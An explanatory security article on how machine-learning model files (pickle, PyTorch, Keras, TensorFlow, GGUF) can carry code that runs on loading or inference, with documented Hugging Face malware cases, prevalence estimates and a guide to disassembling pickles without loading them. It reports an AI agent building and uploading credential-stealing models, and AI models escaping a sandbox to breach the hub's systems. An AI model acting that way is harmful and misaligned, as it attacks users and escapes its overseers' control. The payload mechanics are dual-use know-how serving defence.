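# Malicious code in machine-learning model files: pickle, TensorFlow and PyTorch

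## What a model file contains and when it can run code

A machine-learning model is software whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a computer adjusted during training, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training takes time and computing power, so developers share trained models by saving them as model files and uploading them to a model hub, a public site where others can download them. Hugging Face, one of the most popular hubs, held over 2.1 million models when Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues compared the main ways of sharing models in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). In several common formats, the person who made the file can put instructions in it beside the numbers, and the computer that opens or runs the model will carry them out, even though the file looks like data, much as a photograph does.

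### What goes into the file

Most model files consist mainly of weights, the numbers that training adjusted. The weights are useless without the architecture, which describes the model's layers of calculation and how they connect. *Save, serialize, and export models* (Kovelamudi and Chollet), a guide to the Keras programming library, also lists as parts of a model the optimizer, which is the procedure that adjusts the weights, and the losses and metrics that measure how well training is going. A file in Keras's own `.keras` format is a zip archive that holds the architecture in JSON (a plain-text notation for structured data), the weights in a binary file, and a small record of details such as the Keras version.

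Other libraries differ in what they store in the file. For PyTorch, Inkawhich (2018), in *Saving and Loading Models*, recommends saving only a dictionary that maps each layer to its weights. Anyone who loads such a file must first build the model in Python and then copy the weights in. To resume training later, a developer saves a checkpoint, which adds the optimizer's state, the point that training had reached and the latest loss, and is often two to three times the size of the model alone. TensorFlow's *Using the SavedModel format* describes a SavedModel, the library's native format, as a complete program that contains both weights and computation and runs without the code that built it.

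Some files also contain Python code. A developer can put an arbitrary Python expression in a Keras Lambda layer, and saving the model can write the compiled expression into the file. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, treats this as an instance of a common weakness, the packaging of data together with code. However, a `.keras` file does not include the Python code for a developer's own layer classes, so the recipient has to get the definitions from somewhere else. Similarly, when a PyTorch user saves a whole model, the file stores the path to the model's class but not the class's code, and loading fails on a machine that lacks the class.

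Serialisation turns an object in memory into bytes, and deserialisation rebuilds the object from those bytes. Deserialisation is the dangerous step because an object more complicated than a list of numbers may need a function to construct it, and the file has to identify that function. In Python, anything that can be called, such as a function or a class, is a callable. Pickle, Python's built-in serialisation format, lets a file name almost any callable on the machine and supply its arguments. Loading a file that names `print` and supplies the word "hello" harmlessly prints that word, but an attacker would choose a callable that starts another program. The payload is the set of instructions the attacker wants executed on the machine that loads or runs the model.

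Defenders often use lists to control which callables a loading program accepts. With an allowlist, the program accepts only the callables on the list, so its typical error is to reject a harmless model that needs an unusual one. A loading function that uses an allowlist is called a restricted loader. With a denylist, the program accepts every callable except those on the list, so it usually errs by accepting a dangerous one that nobody thought to add.

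### When the code runs

Loading is the best-known point at which a model file can run code. A call such as PyTorch's `torch.load` reads and deserialises the file, and a payload in a pickle can run before the call returns, even if the user never uses the model.

Code can also run when the model makes a prediction, a step called inference. TensorFlow stores a model's calculations as a graph of operations, some of which can read files or send data over a network. *My model is malware to you* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses these legitimate operations to build attacks that take effect when someone runs the model. Loading a pickle file can also return a callable whose payload runs only when the user calls it. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, loaded and ran models under observation and found 41 malicious ones on Hugging Face, all in pickle or in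 formats that can contain it. Of these, 22 acted during loading and 19 when the loaded model was executed. These counts cover only payloads that did something harmful during observation, but they show that a model can load without incident and still run malicious code later.

The moment can depend on the receiving program as much as on the file. GGUF is a format for running language models, and its metadata can include a chat template, a short text with placeholders that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. Such templates use Jinja2, a templating language that can evaluate expressions. JFrog, a software security company, reports that versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72 could run Python code from a malicious template as they loaded the model. In SGLang, a framework for serving language models, a malicious template takes effect later. BeyondMachines' *Critical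 RCE vulnerability in SGLang AI framework via malicious GGUF models* describes a flaw, CVE-2026-5760, through which the code runs when a request reaches the server's reranking function. (A CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.)

Resuming training can mean loading other files besides the model's weights, such as one that stores the state of the random-number generator. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1839* (2026) describes a flaw in how the `Trainer` class in Hugging Face's Transformers library loaded that file, `rng_state.pth`. `Trainer` did not use the PyTorch setting that turns on the restricted loader, so on PyTorch versions below 2.6 a malicious copy of the file could run arbitrary code when it was loaded. Inspecting the main weights file would not have revealed this code. Tenable's *CVE-2026-1839* lists v5.0.0rc3 as the version of Transformers with the fix.

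Code can also arrive alongside a model file instead of inside it. When a program imports a Python script, the script's top-level statements run. PyTorch Hub, which fetches models from the code-hosting site GitHub, relies on this by design. Its `torch.hub.load()` function downloads a repository and executes the model-loading code in it. Digregorio and colleagues point out that the repository can be any public one and that PyTorch Hub does not automatically scan it. This route matters most for files that hold only weights, because the user must get the architecture separately, often from the same stranger who supplied the weights.

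### What the code can reach

Once it is running, a payload is an ordinary program. Ali and Case assume that it has the privileges of the process that runs the model. On a personal machine, that usually means it can reach whatever the user's account can: documents, the SSH keys that open other machines, access tokens for cloud services, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Using an account without administrator rights gives system files some protection but doesn't protect these items, because they belong to the user.

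Ali and Case sort the harmful behaviour they look for into 195 patterns, 83 of which concern information theft. These figures count the variants they described, not how often each occurs. In a typical theft, the program opens a private key, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends the contents. Other patterns cover deleting files or tampering with logs, encrypting a user's files for ransom, mining cryptocurrency, and changing the system so that the attacker keeps access after a restart. An attacker may also control a machine remotely through a reverse shell, in which the victim's machine opens a connection to the attacker and executes the commands that come back over it.

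A malicious model on a shared server can harm more than one user. TensorFlow's security policy warns that anyone who supplies a model to a shared service can execute code in the context of that service, and it leaves the operator responsible for isolating customers from one another. The policy states more generally that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code".

The same policy includes a narrower warning about checkpoints, which hold values but no graph. If a user's program builds a file path from text in a checkpoint, the maker of a malicious checkpoint can change that text to redirect the program to a different file, even though the checkpoint contains no instructions. How much a checkpoint can do therefore depends on the code that reads it.

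### How the formats differ

Digregorio and colleagues sort formats by whether the file is self-contained and how it represents the model. A self-contained file holds everything needed to restore the model with a single loading call. Other files hold only the weights or only the configuration, and the user must provide the model's definition separately. Code-based formats, of which pickle is the main one, serialise the program's objects directly. Data-based formats describe the model in a notation such as JSON, from which the library builds the objects.

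A file can have either property without the other. A PyTorch file containing only weights is code-based, because PyTorch wraps even plain numbers in a pickle, but it is not self-contained. A `.keras` archive is self-contained but not code-based. The table also applies these definitions to safetensors and GGUF, two formats that Digregorio and colleagues left for future work.

| Format | What it stores | Kind | When it could run code |
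|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle and PyTorch (`.pkl`, `.pt`, `.pth`, `.bin`) | Weights alone, or a whole model as Python objects | Code-based; self-contained if it holds the whole model and needs no custom class | On loading, unless a restricted loader refuses the callable; on prediction, if loading returns a malicious callable |
| TensorFlow SavedModel (a directory) | Graph of operations, weights, optional extra files | Data-based; self-contained | On prediction, through operations that reach files or the network; TensorFlow advises treating loading as code execution too |
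| Keras (`.keras`) | Architecture, weights, training settings | Data-based, but Lambda layers can add code; self-contained | On loading, through a Lambda layer if the user turns safe mode off, or through a flaw in the loader |
| HDF5 (`.h5`) | An older whole-model Keras format, or weights alone | Whole model: can include code, self-contained. Weights: data-based, not self-contained | On loading, through a Lambda layer in a whole model; weights alone have no such route by design |
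| ONNX (`.onnx`) | Graph of predefined operations, weights | Data-based; self-contained | Unlikely with the standard operations; extension libraries are separate code |
| Safetensors (`.safetensors`) | Weights and a descriptive header | Data-based; not self-contained | Not from the file by design; scripts beside it still can |
| GGUF (`.gguf`) | Weights, settings, often a chat template | Data-based; self-contained | On loading or on a request, if the receiving program handles the template unsafely |

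A model file's extension does not always show what the file contains. An `.h5` file may hold a complete Keras model with Lambda layers or only weights, and Ali and Case list three kinds of content for `.bin` files, including a raw pickle.

Digregorio and colleagues argue that a data-based format is not necessarily safe, because the risk depends on how much a file can express and on what the library does with it. If a JSON description can name an arbitrary Python function, and the library looks up and calls that function, an attacker can do about as much as with a pickle. The researchers support their argument with six previously unknown vulnerabilities in Keras and in skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, each of which allowed arbitrary code to run.

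Restricting what a file can express makes attacks harder but also limits what developers can store in it. An ONNX model consists of operations from a limited set, which gives an attacker few options, but developers cannot convert many scikit-learn models to it. Safetensors is more restrictive. Its files begin with eight bytes that give the length of a header, which lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the numbers follow. PyTorch's *Safetensors* accordingly describes the format as having no executable content. The recipient still needs code to turn the arrays into a working model, and has to trust that code. The ggml project, which is behind the GGUF format, specifies that one file should contain all the information needed to load the model, but the program that runs the model still supplies the code for the calculations.

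### What the attacker controls

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. Digregorio and colleagues assume an attacker who can create, alter and distribute model files and wants to run arbitrary code on the machine of whoever loads one. The attacker may upload the file to a hub, disguised as a legitimate model, or send it directly by email or cloud storage. The attacker has no prior access to the victim's machine and cannot influence its software, its configuration or the settings the victim passes to the loading function. Ali and Case make similar assumptions and add that the attacker knows the weaknesses of existing scanners (tools that inspect model files for danger) and can test a file against them before publishing it. A clean scan is weaker evidence that a file is safe if the attacker could have tested it this way. The victim still chooses the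 loading function, its settings and the account that runs it.

A model deliberately trained to misbehave, for instance to misread any image that bears a certain mark, is a different problem, because it produces wrong outputs but runs no commands on the host. Malware stored in the weights is also a different problem, because something else has to start it. Wang, Liu and Cui (2021), in *EvilModel*, overwrote parts of the weights with the bytes of real malware. Neural networks have enough redundant neurons that 36.9 MB of malware fitted into a 178 MB image-recognition model with a loss of accuracy within 1%, and the antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal did not flag it. Wang and colleagues assume that a receiver program already running on the target extracts and launches the malware, but an attacker who controls only the model file has no such program in place.

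## What malicious model files have been found, and how often

Most of what researchers know about malicious models in circulation comes from Hugging Face, which is far larger than any other hub. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 popular hubs in July 2024 and found 752,269 models on Hugging Face and 41,346 on the next largest, Spark NLP. By 26 November 2026, Hugging Face had 3,273,389 public model repositories, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). A repository is the folder of files that makes up one upload.

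Nvidia plans to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, but the sale had not closed by 4 December 2026. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the purchase still needs regulators' approval and that the hub would remain independent. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Ownership matters because the hub's owner decides how to scan uploads and when to remove them.

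### Cases since 2024

In late February 2024, JFrog reported that roughly 100 models on Hugging Face did something hidden and unwanted when a user loaded them. Hugging Face's own checks had caught none of them. In an Ars Technica article that l33tdawg (2024) reposted, JFrog's researchers called 10 of the models "truly malicious" because loading them compromised the user's security. Most of the flagged models appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users.

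*Some Models Pose Security Risk* sorts the models JFrog flagged by payload. About half could hijack objects on the user's device, and about 20% opened a reverse shell. That is about 20 models with reverse shells, but JFrog classed only 10 models in the set as "truly malicious", so at least roughly half of the 20 must have been outside that group. A researcher's demonstration and a real attack can contain much the same code. About 95% of the flagged models used PyTorch and the rest used TensorFlow Keras.

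The two PyTorch models that ReversingLabs, another security company, found on the hub are also hard to classify. PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face* dates the discovery to February 2025, although ReversingLabs had reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January. Each model opened a reverse shell to a fixed internet address, and Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either as unsafe. However, neither model imitated a popular one, and one repository's name was a row of zeros. The uploader also compressed the files in a way that PyTorch's `torch.load` cannot open by default. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a proof of concept for a new technique. Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours.

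The files described in Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, look more like a working attack. A single Hugging Face account had uploaded several PyTorch `.pth` files. Loading one ran a command that fetched a script from the internet and executed it without saving it to disk. The script checked the machine's processor type and installed a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider run commands and copy files. The trojan came from VShell, a toolkit that security testers used first and attackers later adopted. It connected to its operator through a Cloudflare service that hid the operator's server. Two of the `.pth` files were only 495 bytes, far too small to hold a useful model. Hugging Face was already displaying a warning about the files. Rapid7 gives no download figures.

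In March 2026 someone uploaded a pickle file disguised as Qwen2, a widely used language model, to Hugging Face. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository with no real weights, only a 10.2 KB pickle that opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. Users had downloaded it 108 times in three days. Every scanner on the site had either found no issue or not yet finished its check.

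A larger campaign using the same disguise began that September. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported on 31 October that the company Pluto Security had traced 31 malicious repositories to seven Hugging Face accounts. The attacker presented the uploads as small test versions of Qwen2 and aimed them at people who run models on servers with graphics processors, which are also useful for mining cryptocurrency. The attack relied on `trust_remote_code`, a setting that lets Python code supplied with a model run on the user's machine, so it needed neither a software flaw nor a pickle.

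The most downloaded of these repositories, `qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. It also removed rival miners, and some versions opened a reverse shell. By 28 October the repository had 28,412 downloads, nearly 90% of the campaign's total of just over 32,000.

Pluto Security found the first wave only because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the linked accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. A later version included a script that could escape a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run software, and take over the host machine. When Antipov's article appeared, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy under another account was still available.

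On 24 November 2026 a new account published a fake Llama model that stole credentials. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. The agent belonged to ARTEX, a tool that uses a language model to attack computer systems, and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report, *The Agent That Robbed Itself*.

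The fake model had three ways to run code: Python files beside the model, two malicious pickles and a malicious chat template. PyTorch 2.6 and later block those pickles by default. The Transformers library blocks the template, but some model servers do not. On many up-to-date machines, the attack would therefore have worked only if the user had allowed the Python files to run. The payload collected passwords and keys from the program's environment settings, along with an access token for Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many machines. It saved them as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company that blocks connections to unfamiliar addresses might still have allowed the upload, because its model servers need to reach Hugging Face.

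The agent's own test run triggered the payload 14 seconds after the upload and exposed the agent's OpenAI key and database password. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model, which had no weights and got no warning from the hub. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Only two of the 13 were presented as usable models. Nine held malformed files uploaded to test how one loader behaved, and the names of the other two suggest that they were for storing stolen data.

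An attack in July 2026 used a malicious dataset against Hugging Face itself. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that AI agents uploaded the dataset over a weekend, exploited flaws in the hub's data-processing software, and reached some internal databases and service credentials. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) identifies two ways they first got in. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed that month that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping a sandbox. The dataset did its damage on the hub's servers, not on the computers of people who downloaded it, and Axios reported no evidence of tampering with public models. An intruder who could alter hosted models would threaten users more than a stranger with a new account, because the malicious files would appear under names people already trust.

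### What the large counts measure

People found these cases one at a time, often because the attacker made a mistake or a researcher was curious. A few groups have searched the hub systematically, and their totals range from five to more than 50,000 models.

MalHug, Zhao and colleagues' system, ran for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face inside Ant Group, a financial technology company, and examined more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets. It extracts the code hidden in models saved as pickles, in related formats, or as Keras HDF5 files with a Lambda layer. For a dataset, it takes the loading script, a Python file that Hugging Face's `load_dataset` function ran by default at the time. MalHug then looks for potentially unsafe functions, traces how data moves between them, and compares the result with known attack patterns.

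Taint analysis, which traces data through a program, helps because the list of potentially unsafe functions includes ordinary ones such as `open`, which many harmless programs use to open files. A program that opens the file where a browser keeps its passwords and passes the contents to a network function is probably stealing them. Zhao and colleagues criticise earlier scanners for relying mainly on library and function names, which can produce both false positives and false negatives. With the stricter method, they found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts. The payloads included reverse shells and programs that stole browser credentials or gathered information about the machine.

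Protect AI, whose scanner checks models on Hugging Face, published a much larger figure in April 2025: 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. An issue is a single scanner finding, and the flagged models averaged nearly seven each. A finding may mean only that a file contains something an attacker could use. ReversingLabs' own scanner flags pickles that can start programs or open network connections. The company says such code does not always indicate malicious intent, but that the model's maker should document it.

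Casey and colleagues (2024) used a broader measure still, counting Hugging Face models saved with unsafe serialisation methods, including pickle. By this measure, a model is vulnerable if its format could carry a payload, whether or not anyone has put one there. The count is useful to someone choosing a format, but it doesn't measure how many attackers are at work.

The large figures therefore shrink at each stage of checking. Some files use a risky format but contain nothing harmful. Others contain a function on a scanner's list but use it for an ordinary purpose. Among the files that do run unwanted code, many are tests, as JFrog found in 2024. The Next Web (2026) reports that adding JFrog's scanner to Hugging Face eliminated 96% of false positives in the detection of malicious models. The share of the original warnings that were false can't be worked out from that percentage, but it is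 a good reason not to treat an older total of flagged models as a total of attacks.

### Rates per 100,000 models

The table converts the counts to a common scale. It includes Düzgün's (2026) scan of every public model repository, which found five malicious ones, all GGUF (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). The rates for JFrog and Protect AI are rough because they are based on the approximate size of the hub instead of the number of models searched.

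| Count | What it includes | Divided by | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, 2025 | 51,700 models with at least one unsafe or suspicious issue | 2.1 million models (hub size in 2025) | About 2,500 |
| JFrog, 2024, all flagged | About 100 models that did something unwanted on loading | 752,269 models (hub size in July 2024) | About 13 |
| JFrog, 2024, "truly malicious" | 10 models | 752,269 models (hub size in July 2024) | About 1.3 |
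| Zhao and colleagues, models | 91 malicious models | 705,000 models examined | 13 |
| Zhao and colleagues, datasets | 9 malicious loading scripts | 176,000 datasets examined | 5 |
| Düzgün, all repositories | 5 malicious GGUF models | 3,273,389 repositories | 0.15 |
| Düzgün, GGUF only | The same 5 models | 226,310 GGUF repositories | 2.2 |

MalHug's rate of 13 per 100,000, or about one model in 7,700, is the most useful of these because it comes from a known number of models and a method that examined what the code did. The matching figure for JFrog's flagged models is partly a coincidence, since Hugging Face was smaller in February 2024 than in July and JFrog may not have searched all of it. Comparing JFrog's two rows is still useful because it shows that changing only the definition of "malicious" changes the figure by a factor of ten.

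MalHug's figure is best read as a minimum for the share of models that would run hostile code. MalHug examined pickle, related formats and Keras HDF5 files, so it would have missed a malicious TensorFlow graph or chat template. Zhao and colleagues classed GGUF as secure based on what was known in 2024, but Düzgün's five models have since shown that attackers can use it. Attackers can also avoid the functions and patterns that a detection tool looks for. The scanners on Hugging Face missed the ReversingLabs models, the most popular fake Qwen2 model and the ARTEX agent's second upload. Payloads that wait until someone uses the model are also hard to detect, as in some of the 41 models that Ali and Case caught by running them.

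Removals also lower the count. Düzgün's scan covers the hub only as it was on 26 November 2026. Hugging Face had disabled the ARTEX agent's 13 repositories two days earlier and had removed many of Pluto Security's 31 in the weeks before. Those two campaigns involved 44 repositories, nearly nine times as many as the scan found. None of these surveys covers private repositories or models that attackers email directly, and most omit the smaller hubs.

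MalHug's count is a minimum for models with hostile code but not for real attacks, because MalHug classifies models by their code, which may not show whether the uploader was a criminal or a researcher. If most of MalHug's 91 models were tests, as most of JFrog's were, the rate of real attacks would be closer to 1 or 2 per 100,000, before allowing for those that MalHug missed. The distinction matters little to users, since an abandoned test that opens a reverse shell is still unsafe to load.

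These rates are averages, not the chance that a particular download is malicious. The known cases cluster in new or obscure accounts, in copies of popular models and in repositories with very small files or no weights. Downloading Qwen2 from its original publisher is probably much less risky than average, while downloading a "tiny" version from an unknown account is riskier.

### Why downloads are not victims

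Download counts overstate the harm from these incidents, or at least how precisely it was measured. Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the underlying figure is 2,428 downloads. A download leads to an infection only if someone loads or runs the model with software and settings that let the payload work. People who downloaded a fake Qwen2 model were safe from its script if they left `trust_remote_code` off, and `torch.load` would by default have raised an error on the two ReversingLabs models.

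Pluto Security's researchers warn that their download total is not the number of infected servers. Their other evidence suggests a smaller operation, though it is not enough to count the infected servers. They estimate that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in the cryptocurrency Pearl. They also saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

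Attackers may also inflate download counts, since a popular model looks more trustworthy. HiddenLayer, a security company, investigated a fake OpenAI repository that carried information-stealing malware and showed 244,000 downloads. According to Claw Times, HiddenLayer found that most of the 667 accounts that liked the repository appeared to be automatically generated, and that the downloads might be artificial too. Automated systems can also add downloads without an attacker being involved. For example, Ant Group's copy of the hub held hundreds of thousands of models that its staff may never have opened.

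Download counts can also understate how widely a model has spread, because one person can download it once and install it on many servers, or upload it again somewhere else. Faisal reports that a copy of one of the five GGUF models was still available on Ollama, another service for sharing language models, after Hugging Face had disabled the originals. Hugging Face's counter would not include downloads from Ollama.

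## How a pickle file runs code, and how to read one without loading it

When Kellas, Li and colleagues published *PICKLEBALL* (2025), a study of how to load pickle files safely, almost all of the malicious models on Hugging Face used pickle. The format suits attackers because a pickle file is a short program that rebuilds an object, and the program can call functions. Because the file is a program, anyone can also list its instructions without executing them, and a reader who knows roughly six of these instructions can follow most of what a small file would do.

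### The pickle machine

Python's developers call the part of Python that executes these programs the pickle machine. According to the comments in Python's source code, it keeps objects in two places, the stack and the memo. The stack is a pile, and most instructions put an object on top or take objects off the top. The memo is a numbered store from which the program can fetch an object again, so the file needs to describe an object only once, even if it appears twice in the model.

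The program is a stream of one-byte opcodes, some followed by an argument such as a number or a piece of text. The machine executes each opcode once, in order, until it reaches STOP. Python's `pickle.load` then returns the object on top of the stack.

Pickle has about 70 opcodes, and most only build or rearrange simple values such as numbers, text and lists. The table shows the ones that matter for security. A tuple is a fixed sequence of values, and here it holds the arguments for a call.

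| Opcode | On the stack before (top at right) | What the machine does | On the stack after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | nothing needed | Reads a module name and a callable's name from the file and imports the callable | the callable |
| STACK_GLOBAL | module name, callable's name | Takes both names off the stack and imports the callable | the callable |
| REDUCE | callable, tuple of arguments | Calls the callable with those arguments | whatever the call returned |
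| NEWOBJ | class, tuple of arguments | Creates an instance of the class | the instance |
| BUILD | object, saved state | Sets the object's attributes | the same object, changed |
| STOP | finished object | Ends the program and returns the object | nothing |

The GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes together let a pickle file call almost any function on the machine. A restricted loader, such as PyTorch's, limits what the file can import.

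The other opcodes can also run code. NEWOBJ calls the class's `__new__` method. BUILD passes the saved state to the object's `__setstate__` method if there is one, and otherwise copies the values directly into the object. Importing a module runs its top-level statements, so *Never a dill moment* (2021), from the security company Trail of Bits, treats GLOBAL as dangerous by itself. The risk from a bare import is smaller if the attacker controls only the model file, because the module must already be on the victim's machine. The risk is greater if the victim has also downloaded the attacker's Python scripts into a folder that Python searches for modules.

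The pickle machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, but a single REDUCE can call `exec`, a built-in function that runs any Python text passed to it. That text can contain any loops and conditions an attacker wants.

### Why honest objects need `__reduce__`

Pickle has dedicated opcodes for Python's basic types but can't have one for every class that programmers define. For an ordinary object of such a class, Python records the class's name and the values of the object's attributes. Some objects need more, such as a tensor (the kind of array that holds a model's weights), which may depend on memory or files that only a particular function can set up.

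A programmer can therefore give a class a `__reduce__` method, which returns a callable and a tuple of arguments. In an example from Kellas and colleagues, a small tensor class has a `__reduce__` method that returns a function for reading weights from a file, along with the file's name. When a user saves the tensor, Python calls `__reduce__` and writes the function's name and the filename into the pickle. When someone loads the pickle, the machine calls the function with that filename and puts the resulting tensor on the stack. According to Python's *pickle*, the manual page for the module, `__reduce__` can return up to four more items, including a saved state for BUILD to apply.

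The `__reduce__` method runs only during saving. The file then contains the name of a callable and some arguments, and the pickle machine cannot check that the callable rebuilds anything. An attacker can write a class whose `__reduce__` returns an unrelated function, save one instance and send the file to someone who doesn't have the class. The attacker can also skip the class and write the opcodes directly.

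Pickle stores functions and classes by name, without their code, so a standard pickle can call only what Python can import on the victim's machine. This limit helps defenders very little, because Python's standard library includes functions that start other programs, delete files and open network connections.

### A harmless example, step by step

The following class tells Python to rebuild its objects by calling `print` with the word "hello":

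```python
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("hello",))

data = pickle.dumps(Greeting())
```

Running this code prints nothing, because `__reduce__` returns the `print` function without calling it. The word appears only when someone runs `pickle.loads(data)`. In Python 3.14, which uses version 5 of the pickle format by default, `data` is 45 bytes long. The table shows its disassembly, a readable list of its opcodes, with the stack after each step.

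| Byte | Opcode and argument | What happens | Stack afterwards (top at right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | PROTO 5 | Declares the format version | empty |
| 2 | FRAME 34 | Marks the next 34 bytes as one block | empty |
| 11 | SHORT_BINUNICODE 'builtins' | Puts a piece of text on the stack | 'builtins' |
| 21 | MEMOIZE (as 0) | Copies the top object to the memo | 'builtins' |
| 22 | SHORT_BINUNICODE 'print' | Puts a piece of text on the stack | 'builtins', 'print' |
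| 29 | MEMOIZE (as 1) | Copies the top object to the memo | 'builtins', 'print' |
| 30 | STACK_GLOBAL | Imports `print` from the module `builtins` | the function `print` |
| 31 | MEMOIZE (as 2) | Copies the top object to the memo | the function `print` |
| 32 | SHORT_BINUNICODE 'hello' | Puts a piece of text on the stack | the function `print`, 'hello' |
| 39 | MEMOIZE (as 3) | Copies the top object to the memo | the function `print`, 'hello' |
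| 40 | TUPLE1 | Wraps the top object in a tuple | the function `print`, ('hello',) |
| 41 | MEMOIZE (as 4) | Copies the top object to the memo | the function `print`, ('hello',) |
| 42 | REDUCE | Calls `print('hello')`, so the word appears on the screen | None |
| 43 | MEMOIZE (as 5) | Copies the top object to the memo | None |
| 44 | STOP | Returns the top object | empty |

The user gets `None`, Python's value for "nothing", instead of a `Greeting` object, because `print` returns `None`. The word "Greeting" does not occur in the file.

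Harmless files contain the same pattern. In *How to Make Hugging Face to Hug Worms*, Zhou disassembles a harmless pickle of a small vocabulary, which stores its words in an `OrderedDict`, a standard Python dictionary type. The file imports `OrderedDict`, puts an empty tuple on the stack and uses REDUCE to call it. The presence of REDUCE is therefore weak evidence that a file is malicious, and a reader has to check which callables the file imports and what arguments it gives them.

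### An error comes too late

The pickle machine executes each opcode as it reads it, and a later error does not undo the effect. The example above ends with a full stop, the byte that encodes STOP. If someone replaces it with a question mark, which is not a valid opcode, `pickle.loads` still prints "hello" before reporting an error. Trail of Bits describes pickle as a streaming format, meaning the machine can start building an object while the rest of the file is still arriving over a network.

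Epler (2002), in *Exploit for a security hole in the pickle module for Python versions*, demonstrated this on the Python mailing list with a pickle that named the built-in function `open` and created an empty file in a temporary folder. Python then raised an exception, but the file already existed.

For the same reason, a program can't make a pickle safe by checking the result after loading. Made of Bugs' *Exploiting misuse of Python's "pickle"* (2011) describes a server that accepted a pickled login token. The server checked the token's cryptographic signature, but it had to deserialise the token to find the signature, so a stranger's code could run before the check. Python's developers recommend signing pickles to detect tampering. This works only if the program verifies the signature on the raw bytes before loading them. It also protects only against people who lack the signing key, so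 a malicious publisher can still put a valid signature on a harmful pickle.

Someone who tries to load a stranger's model and gets an error message should therefore assume that any payload may already have run.

### Listing the imports of a PyTorch file

Python's *pickletools* module includes a disassembler for pickle files. The command `python -m pickletools -a file.pkl` prints every opcode with its position, argument and a short description, without executing any of them. The similar command `python -m pickle file.pkl` loads the file to display the result, which executes the opcodes, so it is unsafe for untrusted files.

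A PyTorch file usually needs one more step because PyTorch has saved models as ZIP archives by default since version 1.6. Wickens, Janus and Bonner (2022), in *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware*, explain that the weights are in binary files and that a pickle named `data.pkl` contains the instructions for rebuilding each layer or tensor from them. The pickle refers to the binary files by identifiers, which keeps it small enough to inspect even when the model takes up many gigabytes.

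The script below opens the archive, finds each pickle in it and prints the opcodes that fetch callables. It does not load the model or require PyTorch.

```python
import pickletools, zipfile

IMPORTS = {"GLOBAL", "STACK_GLOBAL", "INST", "EXT1", "EXT2", "EXT4"}

with zipfile.ZipFile("model.pt") as archive:
    for name in archive.namelist():
        if name.endswith(".pkl"):
            for op, arg, pos in pickletools.genops(archive.read(name)):
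                if op.name in IMPORTS:
                    print(name, pos, op.name, arg)
```

INST is an older opcode that imports a callable and calls it in one step. The three EXT opcodes look up a callable by number in a registry on the user's machine, and ordinary models don't need them.

PyTorch normally writes its pickles in an older version of the format that uses GLOBAL, so the script prints the imported names directly. STACK_GLOBAL takes the names from the stack, so the script can print only the instruction's position, and the reader has to find the two names in the full listing. They are often on the lines just above, as in the `print` example, but a harmless file may also fetch a repeated module name from the memo.

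The next step is to compare the names with those in an ordinary weights file. The table draws on the lists that Zhou attributes to Hugging Face's scanner and on the functions that Wickens and colleagues found in an unmodified image-recognition model.

| Import | What it does | In an ordinary weights file? |
|---|---|---|
| `collections.OrderedDict` | Keeps the layers in order | Yes |
| `torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2` | Turns stored numbers into a tensor | Yes |
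| `torch._utils._rebuild_parameter` | Marks a tensor as one that training can adjust | Often |
| `torch.FloatStorage`, `torch.LongStorage` | Identify the type of the stored numbers | Yes |
| `builtins.eval`, `builtins.exec` | Run text as Python code | No |
| `posix.system` | Runs an operating-system command | No |
| `builtins.getattr` | Fetches any part of an object by name, including functions the file does not import | No |

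The list takes some care to read because a function can appear under an unfamiliar name. Programmers know `posix.system` as `os.system`, but on Linux and macOS Python records `posix`, the module that defines the function.

Many imports fit neither group. Kellas and colleagues examined the most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle models, and traced the callables in 1,426 of them. In 219 (15.4%), at least one model used a callable that PyTorch's restricted loader does not accept by default. Many of these 36 callables came from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers. An unfamiliar import is a reason to investigate, but in a popular repository it usually has an innocent explanation.

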